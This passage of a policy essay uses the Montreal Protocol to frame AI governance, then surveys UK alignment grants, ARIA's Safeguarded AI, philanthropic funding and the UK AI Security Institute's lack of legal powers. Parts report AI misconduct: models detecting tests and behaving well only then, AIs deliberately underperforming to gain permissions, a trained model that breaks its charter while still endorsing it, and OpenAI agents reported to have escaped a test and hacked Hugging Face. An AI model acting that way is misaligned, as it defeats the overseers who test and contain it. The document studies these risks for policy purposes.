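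Only a few companies made CFCs, which helped governments negotiate and enforce the rules. A common alternative explanation is therefore that the problem was easy, but this concentration can't explain why the deadlock ended, because the industry was just as concentrated during the deadlock.

Substitutes explain more. Cheap ones made the 1978 aerosol ban possible, but in 1987 companies had no ready replacement for CFCs in many other uses. DuPont had largely stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, when stricter rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could develop some within about five years if there was enough demand. Governments could therefore regulate before substitutes were ready, though it helped to know chemists could probably make them. Some critics think DuPont supported the treaty to sell replacements at higher prices. The prospect of profit probably made its decision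 easier, but its resistance to large cuts until March 1988 suggests this was not its plan from the start.

The ozone hole is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses*, reviewed by Parson (1997) in *International Environmental Negotiations*, argues that the hole made precaution seem reasonable even though negotiators had officially set the hole aside. The public had seen satellite pictures of it, and diplomats could hardly forget them. But the European Community kept resisting deep cuts for nearly two years after the discovery. The hole probably had its greatest effect after 1987, once scientists had shown that chlorine caused it.

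### Recovery and continued monitoring

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these projections. In November 2026, American government scientists still expected the layer to recover later this century.

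A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusual winds and estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been the same as in 2000.

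Research has also exposed cheating and gaps in the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The Protocol also exempts chemicals used as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected little to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study estimating that about 3.6% of production leaks, rather than the assumed 0.5%. Use of these ingredients grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

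Some replacements for CFCs, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce them, even though they do not damage ozone. The 2022 assessment estimated that the reduction would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

Monitoring is cheap compared with the harm it can prevent, but governments are neglecting it. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695m to help developing countries comply over the next three years. They also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

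### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who want to copy the Protocol usually have other environmental problems in mind. GESDA suggests that its lessons could apply most directly to PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in fewer ways. One similarity is that only a few companies make the most capable models, so regulators would have few firms to deal with at first. One difference is that AI customers often pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous, while refrigerator buyers don't care which gas cools the food.

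Independent measurement is also much harder for AI. Scientists can sample the air without a chemical company's permission, whereas Strauss and colleagues found that outsiders have little access to records of how people use AI. The Protocol sets limits in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, but regulators have no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared review of the evidence, as the joint ozone review did in 1986. But no treaty requires them to reconsider binding limits when a new edition appears, and a review every four years would be far too slow for AI. A single country could more easily copy the American law of 1977, which funded research and let a regulator act before proof was complete.

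## British grants for AI alignment research

For AI, Britain has adopted only the first half of that combination. The government funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs most of the grant programmes for this research, has no legal power over AI companies.

AISI's main programme is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15m. By February 2026 it had £27m and had chosen its first 60 projects, or about £450,000 per project.

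### Who pays and who chooses

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* names sixteen backers. They include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and several venture capital investors. Four are technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The government's announcements give amounts for only two contributions. AWS offered up to £5m in cloud computing credit, according to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total.

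Applicants first described, in no more than 500 words, the problem they wanted to solve. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage.

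Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher, known as a research sponsor. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. Each funder could also score the applications by its own criteria. About one in 13 applicants succeeded, and the winners came from eight countries.

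Grants range from £50,000 to £1m. AISI pays them monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its progress. Grantees can also ask for computing power. They keep in touch with a research sponsor, typically through monthly calls. Companies may get venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business. Researchers own whatever they invent, but the fund receives a free licence to use it.

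UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI pays for directly and six to 24 months for others. These periods are short for research with distant benefits, although AISI did not enforce them strictly.

### What the grants bought

Much of the grant money pays for staff time. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, received enough from the British government to employ five researchers full-time for two years. They are studying AI models that can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass safety checks and still be dangerous in use. The team plans to measure how well models detect tests, look for ways to counteract this ability, and publish its tests and code for anyone to use.

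Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to minimise its tendency to pursue goals of its own, which should make it less likely to deceive people. AI companies have little commercial reason to fund this kind of exploratory work on making AI safe by design.

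At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a new mathematical procedure for adjusting a model during training. Existing procedures produce capable models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new procedure should follow a known probability distribution, and the grant pays for testing it on larger models. The researchers also have to find out whether more predictable training makes a model safer.

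### First results

Two papers from September 2026 give an early idea of what the fund is producing. One is *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), by economists who had made their names in other subjects. They consider how to set rules for an AI whose goals and abilities are unknown. They assume that a capable AI can deliberately do badly in a test, but that a weak one cannot perform like a capable one.

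In a simple version of the model, a company tests an AI and then decides how much freedom to give it. The value of testing depends on whether more capable AIs are better or worse aligned. If they are better aligned, the company can do as well as if it knew everything about the AI from the start. If they are worse aligned, testing doesn't help the company set permissions, because a dangerous AI can underperform to get the permissions meant for a harmless one. The company should then give every AI the same limited permissions. This result is only theoretical, but regulators would need to know how capability and alignment are related before they wrote a rule linking an AI's permissions to its test results.

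The other paper tests alignment midtraining, a method that AI companies already use. Developers usually train a model first on a huge amount of text and later on examples of good behaviour. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model reads many documents about how an AI should behave. Developers hope it will then act on the same principles in situations the later examples do not cover.

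In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which an AI picks ships for trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave all the models 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the models mostly followed the documents they had been trained on, and those trained on the charter obeyed it 90% of the time.

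The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to show a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. Obedience fell from 90% to 13%. But in conversation the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an inspector who relied on interviewing it would have missed the change.

Midtraining did somewhat better at extending good behaviour to new rules. When the final examples illustrated only five of the seven rules, midtraining raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Both models improved but were still far from reliable. The task is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use better methods than they have made public. Even so, a company that relies on midtraining now has a good reason to check its later training data for small inconsistencies.

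### The second round

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI still expected applications to reopen in the summer when it published *Our priority research areas* in March. By August, it thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, but gave no reason. It expected to offer other academic grants.

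One possible explanation is that the fund lost the people who ran it. In June, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, launched a non-profit called Resolution with members of the institute's alignment team. Another founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. AISI may also have wanted to see what the first 60 projects achieved, or it may have thought public grants were less urgent now that philanthropists were giving much more. The departures fit the timing best, but the timing is the only evidence that they were the cause.

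Uncertainty about the next round of grants matters most to researchers who planned around the fund. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again, and 41 of the shortlisted teams had already spent weeks working on theirs in detail. The uncertainty also makes it hard for universities to recruit people to the field.

### Research on AI's effects on society

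AISI's first grant programme was much smaller and covered different research. Its systemic safety grants support work on what happens when hospitals, banks, courts and transport systems depend on AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, so the total is at most £4m. Britain's research councils organised the review of over 300 applications. More than 150 outside experts cut these to 82, a panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

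Several of the projects fill gaps that Delaney, Strauss and their colleagues found in the companies' research. Teams in Edinburgh, London and Leeds received grants to study how AI agents compete, cooperate or collude with one another. Others cover misinformation during emergencies and the use of language models in medicine. AISI also paid a researcher at Nottingham to work out how to investigate AI accidents so that other organisations can learn from them.

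The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces British workplace safety law, received a grant to study AI in high-hazard industries. If the centre finds that an AI system makes a chemical plant more dangerous, the Executive's inspectors could use the result, whereas most alignment researchers have no regulator ready to use their findings.

UK AISI's *Grants* describes another programme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and also offers up to £200,000 per project. The fund asks applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. This is a sensible precaution against crowding out, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim that their research depends on the grant.

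### Mathematical guarantees

Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with more than twice the funding of the Alignment Project. A director runs it on the DARPA model. It originally aimed to prove that an AI system would stay within a set level of risk.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes what such a proof needs. A world model describes mathematically how part of the world behaves. A specification states which outcomes to avoid and how unlikely they must be. A controller, which can be an AI, decides what to do. The proof certificate is an argument that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world, written so that a computer can check it quickly.

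Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam, and the chance of water ever going over the top must be at most 1 in 10,000. A funded project at the University of Birmingham studies a kind of certificate that would assign a danger score to every possible state of the dam. The score is never negative and is at least 1 whenever water goes over the top. If the score never rises on average from one hour to the next while the AI operates the gates, the chance of an overflow is no greater than the starting score. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game who starts with 1p has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £1. A starting score of 0.0001 therefore meets the specification, and the checker does not have to simulate every possible future.

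The proof applies only to the model of the dam. If the model assumes that the gates never jam, the proof guarantees nothing about the real dam once a gate jams. Engineers can model a dam fairly well, but nobody has a similarly good model of a chatbot that talks to millions of people, or a precise definition of all the harm it might do to them.

By September 2026 ARIA's stated goal had changed to using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and physical systems. The emphasis had moved from guaranteeing the safety of AI to using AI to guarantee the safety of other systems. The original design also had a separate part for training AI to write the models and proofs, but the current one has only tools and applications. General-purpose AI has become much better at mathematics and programming since the programme began, so ARIA may no longer need to fund special training.

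Some of the old work continues, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents. Several of the other theoretical projects have closed, and ARIA is offering new money for cybersecurity. A director can change course without waiting for a grant round to end, which is useful in a fast-moving field but hard on researchers whose work no longer fits. If the new plan succeeds, it could make power grids harder for any attacker, human or AI, to break. By reducing one of the dangers of AI, it would in effect act as a substitute for regulation.

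### Philanthropy on a larger scale

In July 2026 Resolution received a $160m grant (about £120m) from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This was more than four times what the Alignment Project had raised from all its backers. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is certain and the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project publicly announced its winners more than five months after its application deadline.

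Resolution wants better reasons to believe that an AI that behaves well in testing will also behave well where nobody can easily check. It plans to pursue several theories at once, use AI to speed up the work, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it because they want to be free to say so loudly if they discover that alignment is harder than people think.

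| Programme | Money | What it pays for | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m | 60 grants | An expert panel and the funders |
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £4m | 20 grants | Outside experts, then AISI |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Linked projects with a common goal | ARIA's programme director |
| Resolution | $160m | One organisation | Its own research directors |

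British public money looked more important when the Alignment Project began with £15m ($20m). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which also funds Transformer, had spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Philanthropic funding has since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and an expected total of over $1bn in 2026, for a broader category that includes security and training. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352m, about ten times the Alignment Project's total funding.

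A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10m grant 12 days after the first conversation. The speed is impressive, but the process leaves a few people to decide which ideas get funded. AISI's slower process let hundreds of strangers compete on published criteria.

Public grants are less necessary if philanthropists will pay for the same research. But Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so the field is now limited partly by a lack of researchers. The Alignment Project invited applications from people who had never thought about alignment, and it attracted well-known economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers. It admits that it may take them from other organisations, and it does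 not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Grants to universities can pay to train these beginners, so public and philanthropic funding may work better together than either would alone.

### Company money

AI companies have an interest in what alignment researchers find, because a study could show that a company's safety methods do not work, and a government could use that finding to restrict the company's products.

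OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's gift does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more of those that experts have already reviewed. OpenAI announced the gift five months after applications closed, which supports this claim. However, Anthropic and AWS were involved from the start, and the rules let every funder score applications in its own way. AISI does not say in its guidance how much those scores count.

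The fund's advisers also have connections to companies and grantees. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant. Advisers guide the fund's general direction, and nothing suggests that any of them chose the grantees. AISI told applicants that reviewers would take conflicts of interest into account. Expert advisers with no connections would be hard to find in such a small field.

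AISI told applicants that it would decide on any publication restrictions case by case, depending partly on who was funding the work. A general right to publish would better protect researchers who find something embarrassing for a funder.

The early evidence of the fund's independence from its company backers is encouraging. The Alignment Project helped pay for the study by Baines and colleagues, which found serious weaknesses in midtraining. Four months earlier, researchers at Anthropic, one of the fund's backers, had reported good results from a similar method in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026). But a single critical paper cannot rule out company influence over which questions researchers ask. The fund's two main questions are how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things and how to design systems that do not try to. Neither addresses whether companies should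 build such systems at all. A fund without company money might have chosen the same questions, so this is not evidence of interference.

Some critics worry more about dependence than about bias. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, who warns against relying too much on foreign technology companies. Boost has a commercial interest in the matter because Civo competes with AWS. But grantees who run experiments on AWS's free computers do depend on a funder for computing power as well as money.

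### The Health Effects Institute

Mixed funding has a much longer record in American research on air pollution. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, has studied the health effects of vehicle emissions since 1980. For most of its history, the EPA and the motor industry have each paid half of its core budget. Both had reason to want the institute, because the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 barred car makers from using emission controls that themselves created an unreasonable health risk, and neither side trusted studies the other had paid for.

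The institute keeps its funders out of its scientific work. Its board is independent of both funders, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. Another committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work. The institute publishes this review alongside the results but does not recommend policies.

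The Health Effects Institute's hardest test began with a 1993 Harvard study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on this study, and on a larger one of about half a million people, when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the Institute to arrange an independent check.

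The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the confidential records. The team checked the data against the original documents, repeated the calculations, and tested many other explanations for the deaths. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, compared with 26% in the original analysis. It also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths in the larger study, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to particles alone.

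The reanalysis came out three years after the EPA set the 1997 limits, but it made them harder to dismiss. The EPA drew on it in its next review and cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre in 2006. Critics continued to object, and in 2018 the EPA itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public, which would have affected the Harvard research.

Car makers had thus helped fund a check that supported stricter rules, which shows that industry money need not compromise research. The Alignment Project has copied some of the protections, such as a panel separate from the research sponsors. It could go further by pooling the companies' money, ending their right to score applications, guaranteeing publication, and having a second committee review the results.

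The reanalysis also suggests how outsiders could check AI companies' private safety records without publishing them. A trusted team could examine a company's tests, repeat some of them, and report whether the results justified the company's conclusions. Harvard agreed to such a check because its study supported a federal rule and was under attack in Congress. AI companies would have less reason to agree until a rule depended on their data.

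## The UK AI Security Institute: testing and research without legal powers

Several AI companies let AISI examine their models before release. The companies can refuse access at any time, and no British rule depends on what AISI finds.

AISI pays for other people's research, through the Alignment Project and similar programmes, and also tests the most capable models itself. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech Narayan (2026) gave as minister for AI. These experts try to find out what a new model can do and how criminals or hostile states might misuse it. They might, for example, have it attack a practice computer network to see how far it can break in, or try to trick it into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. If they find a serious flaw before release, the company has time to fix it.

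### Access by agreement

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where companies agreed to submit their new models for testing. That year the government also set up the institute as a research organisation inside a department. The institute cannot force companies to hand over their models, because Parliament has never passed a law that would allow it.

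Despite the agreement, the institute could not get early access to some developers' models, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name any company that withheld its models. Bad publicity was about the only penalty available, because the companies had broken no law.

### The promised law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, made a similar commitment. At one stage the government was drafting a bill on the dangers frontier AI poses to public safety, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

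The government had still not introduced one by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

By then the companies' voluntary promises looked weaker. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether such promises were still enough. In a letter later in September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of another committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not say when it would decide or what evidence would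 settle the matter.

In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed looking at whether a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and related rules could deal with AI systems that evade human control. Ministers would also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. But the bill mainly sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, power and water, and for the data centres and IT companies that support them. Its duties fall mostly on organisations that an AI might attack, whereas the manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build AI. At the start of December 2026 the government still had no bill before Parliament that would keep that promise.

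### A request from Washington

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI has typically tested such models before release. On 24 September the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the official explanation, which was that the companies were American and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received them.

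Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the first of two times within a month that the company did not submit a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. AISI probably went without some models for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

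A third party asked the companies to stop cooperating with AISI, and at least one did, although they had not quarrelled with AISI. British ministers could only ask for the decision to be reversed, and AISI could not make up for the loss by working harder. AISI's researchers can test a model as customers once it is on public sale, but by then a warning comes too late to prevent the release. They could not test Mythos 5.1 even as customers.

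A British law would have been of only limited help. It could have made early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to resist the White House or to delay their British launches. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the condition would not have applied to that model. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, whose governments can give them orders that conflict with British ones.

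The quick reversal can also count in favour of the voluntary system. Britain got access back without a court case, perhaps because American officials value AISI's work. But the two governments were also discussing the models, so it is hard to know how much AISI's reputation mattered.

### Inspectors without a law

In his October speech Narayan defended AISI by comparing it with Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which at first had four people for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government facing a new technology needs institutions "with deep expertise" as well as laws.

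This is a good argument for funding AISI before a law exists. Nobody can enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without knowing how to measure them, and it takes years to gather people who know how. But the Factory Act of 1833 created the four inspectors' jobs and also let them enter any mill while it was working. AISI has the experts but no such right of entry, whereas early factory laws had failed for lack of inspectors. Narayan did say that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

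### The October spending plan

Twelve days after the speech, the chancellor, John Healey, announced more money for AISI and for several kinds of defence against AI-assisted attacks. The table shows the security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Recipient | New public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Testing models, studying their risks and developing technical standards |
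| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weak points in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |

The £130m for the last two items is for near-term security. Attackers are already using AI, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are not a neglected long-term risk in the way that alignment is, because a bank or hospital that fixes its software benefits straight away, so victims have strong reasons to pay for protection themselves.

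Biosecurity is harder to classify as near-term or long-term, because a system that spots an unusual virus would be useful in an ordinary flu season and might also prevent a catastrophe decades from now. Shulman and Thornley proposed spending $400bn, most of it on measures of this kind.

Only the £120m for AISI is likely to pay for much research on how to keep control of future AI systems. The Treasury mentions testing and standards in its description but gives no separate sum for alignment. The £120m is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27m and about the same as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. How much goes to distant risks will depend on AISI's priorities. Urgent work, such as dealing with a model that could soon break into a power station, will compete for the same staff and is likely to take precedence over theoretical work on how more advanced models might deceive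 their makers.

### Credits in place of cash

OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute up to £200m to the AI Biosecurity Lab, in credits and access to their models rather than cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds this to the £100m of public money and describes the lab as having up to £300m in backing.

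A credit lets the lab use a company's models up to a set value without paying. It is worth as much as cash if the lab would have bought the same service anyway, but the lab cannot use it to pay a biologist or buy laboratory equipment. A credit may also cost the company much less than its stated value. If the company charges £1 for computing that costs it 40p to provide, £200m of credits costs it £80m.

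Computing time is still valuable to a lab that plans to search for biological threats with AI, and the companies have less to fear from its findings than from AISI's. The bigger worry is the government's bargaining position. Ministers rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to unreleased models, and now for as much as two-thirds of a new laboratory's announced resources, so they may become more reluctant to impose rules that the companies dislike.

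Onwurah raised a related concern about ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. In her letter, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ARIA would protect commercial information from the projects it funds.

### Ten gaps

The most detailed case for a law came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It began its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to the companies. AISI appeared at the same hearing, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

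The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but points out that AISI is not a regulator. The committee writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. If AISI decided that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the company's own testers disagreed, ministers could ask the company to delay the release but could not require it to.

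The committee found ten gaps in the British system. The table sets each of them beside what further research could add.

| Gap | What more research could add |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Estimates of the risk, though Parliament must decide how much to accept |
| No legal power to examine models | Nothing |
| No independent checks on companies' safety claims | Better ways of checking, where companies allow it |
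| Weak controls on training and on models used inside companies | Better ways to contain AI systems |
| No proof of safety before release | Better tests |
| No duty to report incidents | Lessons from the incidents that companies choose to report |
| No power to restrict or stop a model's release | Earlier warnings |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | Models that are harder to misuse once people have copied them |
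| Inadequate liability and compensation | Evidence about what caused the harm |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

Research helps most where companies want to act but do not know how. For instance, it could show OpenAI how to build a test environment that agents cannot escape. It helps much less where a company knows about a danger and would rather others did not know about it. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

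Open-weight models are hard for any British law to control. Their makers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can copy it and run it privately. The committee notes that Chinese companies are producing more and more of these models. A British regulator could stop a British company from publishing one, but it could not recall a Chinese one that people had already downloaded. In that case, research on defences may protect the public better than a power to stop releases.

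The committee proposes five approaches that would work together, rather than relying on one law: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also wants more flexible regulation that can keep up with the technology.

### The prime minister's answer

The government normally has two months to reply to a Commons committee, so ministers have until mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a first answer on 30 November, when senior MPs questioned him. He had just received a letter from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

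The letter warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee's chair, includes the passage Burnham read aloud. AISI believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also said that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

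Burnham then proposed four international guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. AI should be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, thought these principles echoed many of those in its report. The two sets overlap on reporting and independent checks, but these principles include no power to stop a release, no compensation for victims and no protection for whistleblowers. Burnham also wants to achieve them by agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

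AISI's research informed what the government said. Burnham quoted its conclusions and named it among the reasons for his statement. He also cited his conversations with AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. Neither the research nor the companies' worries had yet led to a binding rule.

### Why AISI might stay a research body

Some of AISI's advantages come from its lack of legal powers. A company may be more willing to show its unreleased model and its mistakes to researchers who cannot fine it. Scientists may also prefer to work for an organisation that runs experiments than for one that issues licences and defends them in court. The Commons committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. AISI already finds it hard to keep talented staff, as the departures to Resolution showed.

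The objection is that a respected research body makes the lack of a law easier to accept. When MPs ask what the government is doing about dangerous AI, ministers can point to AISI's experts and larger budget. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Each successful test gives the government more reason to trust the voluntary system, but reveals little about what a company would do if a test threatened an important launch.

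There is some evidence that research has become a political substitute for regulation in Britain. The government has increased AISI's funding while leaving its promise of a law unfulfilled for more than two years. But Rishi Sunak's government created the institute before Labour made that promise, so AISI cannot have been set up to avoid keeping the promise. Ministers have not withdrawn the promise, and they have other reasons to hesitate that would exist without AISI, including the fear of driving away investment or offending the US government.

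Parliament could give AISI a legal right to access and test AI models without making it a regulator. Britain already separates these roles in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally demand evidence but does not punish anyone, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. AISI could likewise keep its research staff and test models, while a separate regulator decided whether to stop a release. Companies might become more guarded if they knew the regulator would see AISI's results, but they could not refuse the test, which would be worth some loss of frankness.

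### Evidence for other governments

Most governments have no institute like AISI and cannot test frontier models themselves. Britain helps supply them with evidence through the *International AI Safety Report*, which it commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, AISI provides its secretariat, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend particular laws.

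The report is a public good that civil servants in any country, such as Kenya or Chile, can read for free. If an AI company paid for such a summary of the evidence against its own products, few people would trust it. Because the field changes quickly, the experts have published shorter updates between the main editions.

The report is limited by the research available to its writers, and companies keep much of the best evidence private. The 2026 edition warned that models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Outside experts could study this more easily if they could compare a company's test results with its records of how the same model behaved after testing.

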